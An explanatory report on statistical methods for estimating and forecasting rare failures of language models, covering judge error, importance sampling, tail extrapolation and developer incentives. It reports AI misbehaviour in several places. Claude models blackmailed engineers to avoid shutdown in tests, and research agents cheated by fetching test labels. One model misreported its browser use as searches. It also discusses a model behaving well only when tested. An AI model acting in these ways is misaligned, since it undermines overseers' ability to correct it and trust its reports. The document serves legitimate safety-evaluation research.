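It is impractical for people to read 235,000 transcripts, so a language model usually judges them. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good outputs. In a million outputs, there are 100 failures and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of the flags are correct, and the measured failure rate is about 11 times the true one.

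In general, if θ is the true failure rate, r the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

When θ is tiny, the second term dominates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) puts the relative error at about f/θ, which is 10 in this example. Its account of the false alarms is a little reassuring, because most involved borderline rather than harmless content.

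False alarms can outnumber real failures even when failures are much more common than one in 10,000. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that check papers' reference lists for faulty entries. If 2% of entries are faulty, about 24 of every 25 flags by GPT-5.1 are false alarms, which implies that it flagged sound entries about half as often as faulty ones. Even the best tool gave four or five false alarms for each real catch when 1% to 2% of entries were faulty. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports a similar problem at MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 automated evaluators on live traffic. Even with a false-positive rate as low as 1%, false alarms swamped the real failures and overwhelmed reviewers.

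Evaluators can try to correct the measured rate with algebra. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates on examples that people have labelled and then adjusting for them. Solving the equation above for the true rate gives

θ = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

This correction works well for common failures, but for rare ones it requires knowing f, the judge's false-positive rate, almost perfectly. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and f is 1.1 in 1,000. An evaluator who believes f is 1.0 in 1,000 will get a corrected failure rate of 2 in 10,000, double the true rate. Even estimating f with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100 false alarms, which means checking the judge on about 100,000 good outputs.

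A pass mark has the same weakness. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same formula to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged share. A limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 11 in 10,000, ten of which allow for the judge's mistakes.

Judges also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of agents that carry out transactions for customers, and estimated that it caught only 18% to 22% of the kinds of defect present. With a judge like that, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%. If a judge reports no defects, no correction can put an upper bound on the true rate until people check some of the outputs themselves.

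A better remedy for false alarms is a second stage in which people read every output the judge flagged. In the example, they read 1,100 outputs instead of a million and find the 100 real failures. They don't need to know f to do this.

Stratified sampling extends the review to outputs that the judge passed. Evaluators sort all the outputs into groups by the judge's score, have people read a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size, as *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes:

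estimate = Σ (group's share of all outputs) × (failure rate among those read).

Suppose people read all 1,100 flagged outputs and find 100 failures. They also read 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs that came close to a flag and find four, which implies about 20 in that whole group. They read 1,000 of the remaining 988,900 and find none. The estimate is 120 failures per million outputs. But by the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 is consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000 in the last group, or nearly 3,000 undetected failures.

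A judge with human review can establish a lower bound on a failure rate with little effort, but an upper bound depends on whether the judge's passes can be trusted. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that stratifying saves the most human work when the judge is much more reliable on some groups of outputs than on others and the reliable groups make up most of the outputs. MagicSchool checked its evaluators against a pool of severe failures that they should always catch. This is a sensible test, although failures that people have already recognised may be easier to catch than those nobody has found yet.

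### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, nearly every output from ordinary sampling is fine. Importance sampling draws outputs from a distribution where failures are more common, then corrects the estimate for the difference. In its basic form, it estimates the probability that one fixed prompt produces a failure (the elicitation probability).

Let P(y) be the probability that the system under test gives the answer y, and Q(y) the probability that a second model, the sampling model, gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator then takes four steps.

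1. Draw k answers from the sampling model.
2. Judge each answer to get h(y).
3. Compute each answer's weight, P(y) / Q(y).
4. Average the weighted failures: estimate = (1/k) × Σ [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y).

An answer that the sampling model gives 2,000 times as often as the model being evaluated counts for 1/2,000. The estimate is right on average because the sampling model gives each answer y with probability Q(y), and the answer is weighted by P(y) / Q(y), where P(y) is its probability under the evaluated model. Each failure therefore contributes Q(y) × P(y) / Q(y) = P(y) on average, and adding up P(y) over all the failures gives the evaluated model's probability of failure.

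Suppose the tested system fails on a prompt once in 10,000 answers and the sampling model fails on it once in five. If all the failures have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 draws from the sampling model, the evaluator sees about 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to reach that precision.

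Real gains are smaller, because weights vary. The sampling model must also be able to produce every failure that the tested system can. Suppose the system has two equally likely kinds of failure, and the sampling model produces the first often but the second only once in a million answers. Nearly every set of 500 draws will contain only the first kind and give an estimate half the true failure rate. About one set in 2,000 will contain a failure of the second kind, with a weight of 50, and its estimate will be around 1,000 times too high. These errors average out over very many repetitions, but an evaluator runs the method once. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and treat it as the central difficulty in choosing a sampling model.

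Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the same 313 harmful requests they had put to five small models 10,000 times each. They sampled from altered versions of these models, which gave harmful answers more readily. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, with larger gains for rarer behaviour.

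Sending each request many times also changed the models' ranking. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 answers per request, it gave them to more. A company that chose between the two based on a quick test could have picked the model more likely to fail under heavy use.

The smallest estimates deserve less trust. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the rate of harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary ones, and left out any request for which that sample contained none. Some of their published probabilities, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far too small for this comparison to check. The sampled rates were imprecise, since even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial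 models rarely have.

Evaluators can also use importance sampling on inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. They found that failures clustered in certain versions. When gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, failed a problem about juggling balls, the fraction of blue balls was 2/7 in 82% of cases. By learning where failures clustered and sampling there more often, they reached the same precision with up to 156 times fewer runs.

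On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time, a 2.4-fold difference, though both would score above 99.9%. Detecting this difference reliably with ordinary sampling would have taken about 53,000 runs of each model, with 16 answers per run because Kim and colleagues took a majority vote. The savings over ordinary sampling depend on clustering, however, and were less than fourfold in one setting. The researchers also excluded combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to study.

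*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid wasted runs while sampling only from the model under test. The method pauses many answers partway through, groups them by how likely they look to end in failure, and continues more copies from the groups that look most likely to fail and fewer from the rest. Each group keeps its total probability, which its members share equally. A bad grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

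Methods for estimating the probability of very rare failures can still err in either direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on small models for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some often found no failures and returned zero, while another tended to overestimate. The latter could rank best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, but not when it penalized both errors equally. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether underestimating or overestimating is worse before choosing a method.

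### Sequential conditioning

Testers who can only send prompts and read replies can break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on up to F are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the last step before it).

An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be split into four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and a modest sample can measure every step.

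Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a method called RARETRAP on this idea. They studied replies that run on far too long, which waste computing power, and replies that repeat themselves endlessly. For long replies, the method starts with 1,000 prompts drawn from a fixed random distribution. It keeps the 100 that got the longest replies and makes small random changes to them, accepting a new prompt only if its reply is at least as long as the shortest of those 100. After 900 such trials, it has a new group of 1,000 and repeats the procedure, until at least a tenth of a group reaches the target length. The estimated probability of reaching the target is the share of the last group that reaches it, multiplied by 0.1 for each completed step.

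For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was 20,000 tokens (word fragments). The successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last group reached the target. This gave an estimate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 replies, and the same number of ordinary prompts would have produced about one reply that reached the target. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, 1,900 replies gave an estimate of 1.3%.

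Eshra and colleagues report results with as few as 200 evaluations, but only for behaviours with a probability of at least 10%, where no conditioning was necessary. The rarer behaviours took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. In four settings where they also sampled directly, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

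The figures also don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour. The researchers say this explicitly and present them as a common measure for comparing models. The prompts were strings of 40 tokens chosen at random with the help of a small language model, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. The results also depended heavily on which small model was used. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on 0.9% of those built from another model's.

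Reply length suits this method because a reply must pass 2,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. Many serious failures have no such intermediate stages. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. A score that records only whether the data were deleted provides no intermediate step to aim for, and learning a better score from examples requires examples of the rare failure.

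### Why red-teaming doesn't give a rate

Red-teaming, or adversarial search, means looking for inputs that make a system fail. It is often the quickest way to find a serious weakness, and each failure found gives developers something to fix. But as Yang and colleagues point out, finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't establish how often that failure occurs. Importance sampling and sequential conditioning also seek out failures, but they keep track of how unlikely each one was.

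If an adversarial search succeeds on 30 of 100 attempts, the 30% success rate depends on the attackers as much as on the system. Better attackers or a longer search would raise it with no change in the system. If the search finds no failures, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts weren't a random sample of real use.

OpenAI's system cards report tests on "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these tests and simulated deployments predicted whether harmful outputs would become more or less common from one release to the next. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold, the challenging-prompt tests predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give, and the simulated deployments did so in 12 of 13.

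From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in real traffic. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies in real traffic, while neither model produced any on the challenging prompts. No single factor converts one measure into the other. GPT-5.4's rate of hateful content was about 150 times as high on the challenging prompts as in real traffic, but its rate of help with non-violent wrongdoing was 0% on the prompts and 11 per 100,000 replies in real traffic.

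Thirteen cases from one company are a small sample, and the simulation made large errors of its own. It underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Most of its largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Engineers can reduce those differences, but running more of the challenging prompts wouldn't make those prompts more representative.

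## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

A developer who has tested 1,000 inputs without a failure may still need to predict what will happen when users send a million. A list of passes helps little with this, but each input's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it gets a harmful answer, can help more. Two inputs may both get a safe answer in testing even if one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful one and the other had a 1 in a billion chance. If these probabilities follow a regular pattern among the riskiest test inputs, an evaluator can extend the pattern to untested inputs.

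### Extending the tail as a straight line

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a five-step method that uses m test inputs to forecast how risky the riskiest of n deployment inputs will be. All logarithms are natural.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each test input.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
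3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The usual estimate for the i-th highest is S = i / (m + 1), the share of all inputs that would score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares: log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to a rarity of 1 in n, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, and convert the score back to a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

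The paper prints the formula for ψ(n) with the sign of b reversed, but the version here follows from its own preceding line.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. For the Gumbel family, log S is close to a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to this family. They argue by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used. Because the argument is an analogy, the assumption needs checking against data.

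Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 inputs. The fitted line puts the 1-in-100 input at an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the 1-in-1,000 input at 1 in 10,000. Then a is about −5.68 and b about −19.52. For a million deployment inputs, log n is 13.82, so

ψ = −(13.82 − 19.52) / (−5.68) ≈ −1.004 and p = exp(−exp(1.004)) ≈ 6.5%.

With these numbers, every tenfold increase in inputs multiplies log p by two-thirds.

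| Number of inputs | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

The riskiest input would account for only a small part of the failures. If the same line describes the rest of the tail, answering a million inputs once each would produce about 1.3 failures on average, with a 74% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk, and found that it can be high even when no single input has a high elicitation probability. Answering each of the 1,000 test inputs once would have had only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of revealing a failure.

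The forecast is fragile, though. If the line had put the 1-in-1,000 input at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million inputs would have dropped from 6.5% to 0.13%.

It also needs very small probabilities to work from, and ordinary sampling would take millions of answers per input to estimate them. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by using the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities in a single pass. That probability leaves out every other way of wording the same instructions. Importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues used it, can estimate the chance of any harmful answer.

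### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. For comparison, they used a log-normal fit, which takes the mean and standard deviation of all the scores and so extrapolates from typical inputs.

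For the same substances, they also forecast the aggregate risk for up to 500,000 inputs and the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold.

| Forecast | Mean error, line through the top ten | Mean error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest input | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

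The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an average of 1.7 means that the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50. The errors varied widely, however, and the forecast for the riskiest input was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that share covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The straight line underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 inputs also cut the straight line's mean error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, but reduced the log-normal fit's error by less than 0.1. Extra inputs seem to help mainly by adding more extreme scores, and a method that averages over all the scores makes little use of these.

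In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated p by repeated sampling, counting any answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a key term. Their forecasts had a mean error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. The probabilities were already large, which left less room for error. In another experiment, the inputs were standing instructions for ordinary assistants, and the behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The straight-line forecast again had a lower mean error on single questions, 0.06 compared with 0.12. On scores that combined ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

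In these tests, the longest extrapolation to the riskiest input was 900-fold, from 100 inputs to 90,000. Jones and colleagues stopped there because checking a forecast for a billion inputs would require generating them all. They expect the line to continue, and it may, but forecasting from 1,000 test inputs to a billion is a million-fold extrapolation.

Angell and colleagues ran an easier check with their own estimates of p. They pooled 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests and used a random 30% (the test set) to predict how risky the riskiest of the remaining 70% (the deployment set) would be. They used the share of test inputs above a given threshold to calculate the chance that at least one deployment input would exceed it, and the predictions matched the results well. But the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set, and with 25 rewordings per request, a random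 split puts versions of nearly every request in both sets.

### When the test lacks a kind of input

In the experiments on dangerous substances, one model wrote all the requests about a given substance from one set of instructions, so the requests varied less than those of real users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the same forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The unwanted behaviour was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven open-weight models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

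For example, a line fitted to 250 prompts for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, underestimated the risk of the riskiest of 2,050 other prompts by a factor of about 60. This example was chosen because its error was large, but the forecast extended only to a set about eight times as large as the one used to fit the line.

The forecast assumes that the tail is straight and that the test set includes the kinds of input that score highest in deployment. The second assumption can easily fail when one of those kinds is rare. If it makes up 1 in 5,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, while a million uses will include about 200. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores come only from more common inputs, and extending their line leaves out the dangerous ones.

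Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into parts. Let q(y) be the score that one input in e^y exceeds, so that y measures depth in the tail, and let y₀ = log m, which is about the depth of the highest test score. Then

forecast − actual = T + C − G + a remainder.

- T is sampling noise, equal to q′(y₀) × ξ, where q′ is the slope of the tail and ξ is a random number with the same distribution for every model. The evaluator treats the top test score as a 1-in-m event, but on average it is somewhat rarer than that. With ten points, this makes the line rise too steeply and the forecast too high on average.
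- C comes from curvature and is proportional to −q″(y₀). If the scores level off deeper in the tail, the forecast is too high. If they climb faster, it is too low.
- G is the effect of a rare, high-risk kind of input that deployment contains and the test lacks. It is never negative, so it can only pull the forecast down.

In large tests, the remainder becomes negligible for some tail shapes but stays about as large as T for others. The decomposition probably also explains why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Sampling noise pushed them up, and because the requests were written to one recipe, there was little chance that the test missed a kind of request.

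### Training the model to suit the forecast

If common inputs carry no information about a rare kind, no forecaster can work out the rare scores from them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test part and a large deployment part, fit the line to the test part, and compare it with the highest deployment scores. They then adjust the model to reduce

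Σ w × (forecast − actual)²,

where the sum covers the deployment scores that lie beyond the range of the test part, and the weights w set how much each size of deployment counts.

Without safeguards, the method can make such a forecast accurate by making the model more dangerous. In one run without them, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a score.

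In one experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-0.6B never to reveal a password and then tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts contained attack text optimised by a program, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords not used in training, the new method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. In the other main experiment, an agent crossed grids that were, in rare cases, full of traps. The new method cut the error 14-fold, while ordinary training for better performance cut it 15-fold. The new method did better only after the researchers added a simple correction to both sets of forecasts, which brought the reductions to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

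Part of the gain comes from pushing all the probabilities down and closer together, which leaves less spread to mispredict, rather than from a straighter tail. In a harder version of the password game, the main method cut the squared error 185-fold, but when Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the reduced spread, the error was about five times as large as before training. A gentler version, which kept the scores and their spread near their original values, cut the error 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, and most of that gain remained after the adjustment. They caution that other adjustments would give different numbers. A developer may still value the lower risk, since the main method reduced the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude in the original game.

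However, such training weakens the forecast as evidence, because it adjusts the model to suit the measurement. Afterwards, the scores may be low and regular because the model is safer, or because training has moved the failures outside what the score measures. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so training could have moved the leaks to later tokens. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model in the harder game. Before training, it leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. After training, it leaked in none. Forecasts by five methods not used in training also improved. The researchers recommend checking any model trained this way with measurements that were not used in its training.

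Those checks are good evidence that the password scores were still meaningful. But they don't cover kinds of input that were missing from training, because the new passwords and layouts came with the same kinds of attack and trap as before. The method prevents surprises only from rare inputs that the developer already knows how to produce, and could therefore test directly. Its advantage over direct testing is that many small evaluations can later replace large ones. For an unknown kind of input, G is no smaller than before, and a straight tail on the known kinds might make people trust the forecast too much.

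### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a more ambitious goal, which is to use a network's internal workings to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output without having to find an input that causes one. Suppose a detector flags an action only if its internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once, and a separate feature of the network drives each direction. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, and the features are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small for any test to measure. But this estimate depends entirely on the features being independent. If a single cause switched on all 20 together, the probability would be 1 in 100.

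One general procedure is to describe the distribution of inputs, for example by its means and covariances, and then approximate how each layer of the network transforms it. The description of the final layer gives the probability. The Alignment Research Center considers this version fundamentally flawed, partly because it loses track of where information came from. For example, one layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next might compute the same function again and check that the answers agree. The answers always agree, but the layer-by-layer estimate of the chance of agreement is 50%, as if they were two unrelated coin flips.

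Exact answers are impractical to compute in general, because the problem is at least NP-hard (as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution). The researchers hope for estimates good enough to reveal a system that sometimes chooses to cause harm. In 2024 they said their methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a given token the model's top choice. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and established the true probabilities, from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

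The two importance-sampling methods did best. The next best method splits each recorded internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so n recorded states yield n² artificial ones. Its estimates are biased if the two parts, though uncorrelated, are dependent. A method that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the top token's barely beat guessing a constant.

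Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal methods because searching for inputs that cause failures can be hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but one can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's output as random.

Their ranking depends partly on the scoring. Before comparing the methods, they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out that those probabilities would not be available in a real deployment. Without the adjustment, importance sampling no longer came first. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies sequential conditioning to internal states instead of text. With roughly equal penalties for errors in either direction, it beat all the others on two of the three models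 and tied with the recombination method on the third. The recombination method tends to overestimate, which helps it when underestimates are penalized more heavily.

All of these tests use artificial inputs and look at a single output token. A harmful plan carried out over many steps is much harder to define, and its probability is even harder to estimate.

The Alignment Research Center has since beaten ordinary sampling in a simpler setting, basic feed-forward networks with random weights. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, whereas sampling would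 almost always have returned zero.

The method can do worse than sampling in deeper networks. A bigger obstacle is that it has good guarantees only for untrained networks. Training builds structure into the weights, and Wu and colleagues think an estimator would probably need access to the training history to account for it. Until someone solves this problem, a company can't use the method to assess a model it is about to release.

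### What the forecasts leave out

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. A new feature or group of customers can break that assumption without changing the average much. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two input distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have tails arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. They fitted the password forecast to the mildest family of prompts, and its squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when they deployed the model on the others. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing tests from past use or a small beta release, and updating the forecast while the system is running. Both suggestions are sensible, but records of past use don't include inputs from future users.

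People who want a harmful answer don't send random inputs either. They learn from refusals, share what works and repeat it. In the earlier example, the riskiest of a million inputs had a 6.5% chance of a harmful answer. Someone who found that input and sent it 50 times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one. Because the forecast counts that input as one draw in a million, it is right for ordinary users but greatly underestimates the risk from that person.

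The hardest case is a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. Its measured elicitation probabilities would match those of a well-behaved model, and a larger test of the same kind would only make the false forecast more precise. The Alignment Research Center hopes its methods could help, because a deceptive model would probably mistake a test for real use once in a while. Its chance of causing a catastrophe in a test might therefore be tiny but still well above that of an honest model. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating that chance over a distribution broad enough to include anything the model might meet in deployment. Even this could fail if the model was waiting for an input that testers couldn't construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expected someone to solve later.

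## How developers respond to each kind of target

When customers or regulators judge a developer by one number, the developer has a reason to improve that number even if the system gets worse in other ways. The usual worry about tail targets is that developers will work on rare failures at the expense of what most users experience. Average targets have a similar problem, because a developer can raise its average without fixing the rare failures that do the most damage. How much harm either target does depends on how developers meet it.

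### Four responses to a target

A coding assistant might often leave bugs and very occasionally delete a customer's files. If customers start judging it by how often it deletes files, the developer can respond in four ways.

- It can fix a cause that ordinary and rare failures share. Misread instructions might lead to both bugs and deletions, so an assistant that followed instructions more accurately would produce fewer of each.
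- It can move effort, by taking engineers off bugs and putting them on deletions.
- It can withdraw from risky cases, for example by making the assistant refuse any task that involves stored files.
- It can game the line or the sample. If customers count only deletions of 100 files or more, the developer can cap each deletion at 99. If it knows the test cases, it can train the assistant on those alone.

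The measured deletion rate falls in every case, so customers who look at nothing else can't tell which response they got.

| Response | Actual harm from deletions | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a shared cause | Falls | Fewer bugs |
| Move effort | Falls | More bugs |
| Withdraw | Falls | More refusals |
| Game the line or the sample | Little change | Little change |

Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in a test that used fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow fix and a broad one. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, as would happen if a developer gamed the sample. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. That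 improvement is more likely to reflect a general change in behaviour, because giving advice is a different task from the test.

The AI systems that do the work can game a target even when the developer is honest. Anthropic had Claude agents research ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. After learning that Claude could cheat by taking test labels from a remote server and picking favourable results, the company had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 of the agents' transcripts. It found cheating attempts in 39.

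### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

A small model shows how much damage moving effort can do. A developer has 10 units of effort and spends a on ordinary failures and b on tail failures, so a + b = 10. The losses are

ordinary loss = T / (1 + a) and tail loss = R / (1 + b),

where T and R are what the losses would be with no effort at all. Each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before.

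With T = 4 and R = 1, the total loss is lowest when another unit of effort would reduce it equally in either place. That requires 4 / (1 + a)² = 1 / (1 + b)², so 1 + a must be twice 1 + b. With 10 units to divide, the best split is a = 7 and b = 3, which gives a total loss of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A developer whose customers look at only one of the losses will put all 10 units into reducing that loss.

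| What customers judge | Total loss, T = 4 and R = 1 | Total loss, T = 1 and R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary loss only | 1.36 | 4.09 |
| Tail loss only | 4.09 | 1.36 |

In the middle column, the tail target leads to three times as much harm as the ordinary target. Swapping T and R reverses the result. In this model, the better target therefore depends on whether ordinary or rare failures would do more harm if nobody worked on them. Developers usually know T much better than R.

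The worst results also occur only if customers ignore one of the losses completely. If the tail loss gets 90% of the weight and the ordinary loss 10%, the developer in the middle column chooses a = 3.8 and b = 6.2, and the total loss is 0.97 instead of 4.09. If the tail loss gets 99%, the total loss is 2.09. Real developers nearly always face some pressure over ordinary performance, because users notice when a product gets worse. Most users never encounter a one-in-a-million failure, so pressure over the tail has to come mainly from regulators, large customers, lawsuits and news coverage. The extreme case against tail targets is therefore less plausible than the extreme case against average targets, at least for products in a competitive market.

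### Fixes that lower both losses

Now suppose the developer can also spend c units on shared fixes, and each unit counts as s units towards both losses:

ordinary loss = T / (1 + a + sc) and tail loss = R / (1 + b + sc), with a + b + c = 10.

If s is above 1, shared work is the quickest way to lower either loss. A developer will choose it whichever loss customers use to judge the system, so the conflict disappears. With s = 1.2, all the effort goes into shared work, and the total loss for T = 4 and R = 1 is 5/13, or about 0.38.

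Shared work can be worth doing even when s is lower. At the best split between a and b, an extra unit of either reduces the total loss equally, and a unit of c reduces it by s times as much as a unit of each combined. Shared work therefore reduces the total loss more than separate work does whenever s is above one-half. When s is between one-half and 1, shared work benefits users as a whole, but a developer with a one-sided target will ignore it. With s = 0.8, ten units of shared work would bring the total loss down to 0.56, while developers with one-sided targets would end up at 1.36 or 4.09.

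Shared fixes can also run out. If only four units of shared work are available at s = 1.2, a developer with a tail target does those first and puts the other six units into the tail. The total loss is then 0.77, compared with the lowest possible total of 0.51, so some conflict remains, but far less than without the shared work.

### Rewarding one measured task among several

Economists studied this problem before AI companies faced it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when it can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

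In their model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees noisy measures of performance and pays a fixed sum plus a reward for each measured unit. Workers dislike pay that depends on luck, so a strong reward for a noisy measure is expensive. When the tasks don't affect each other, the best reward rate for a task is

α = B / (1 + r × C × σ²),

where B is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the worker's aversion to risk, C is how steeply the personal cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The noisier the measure, the weaker the reward should be.

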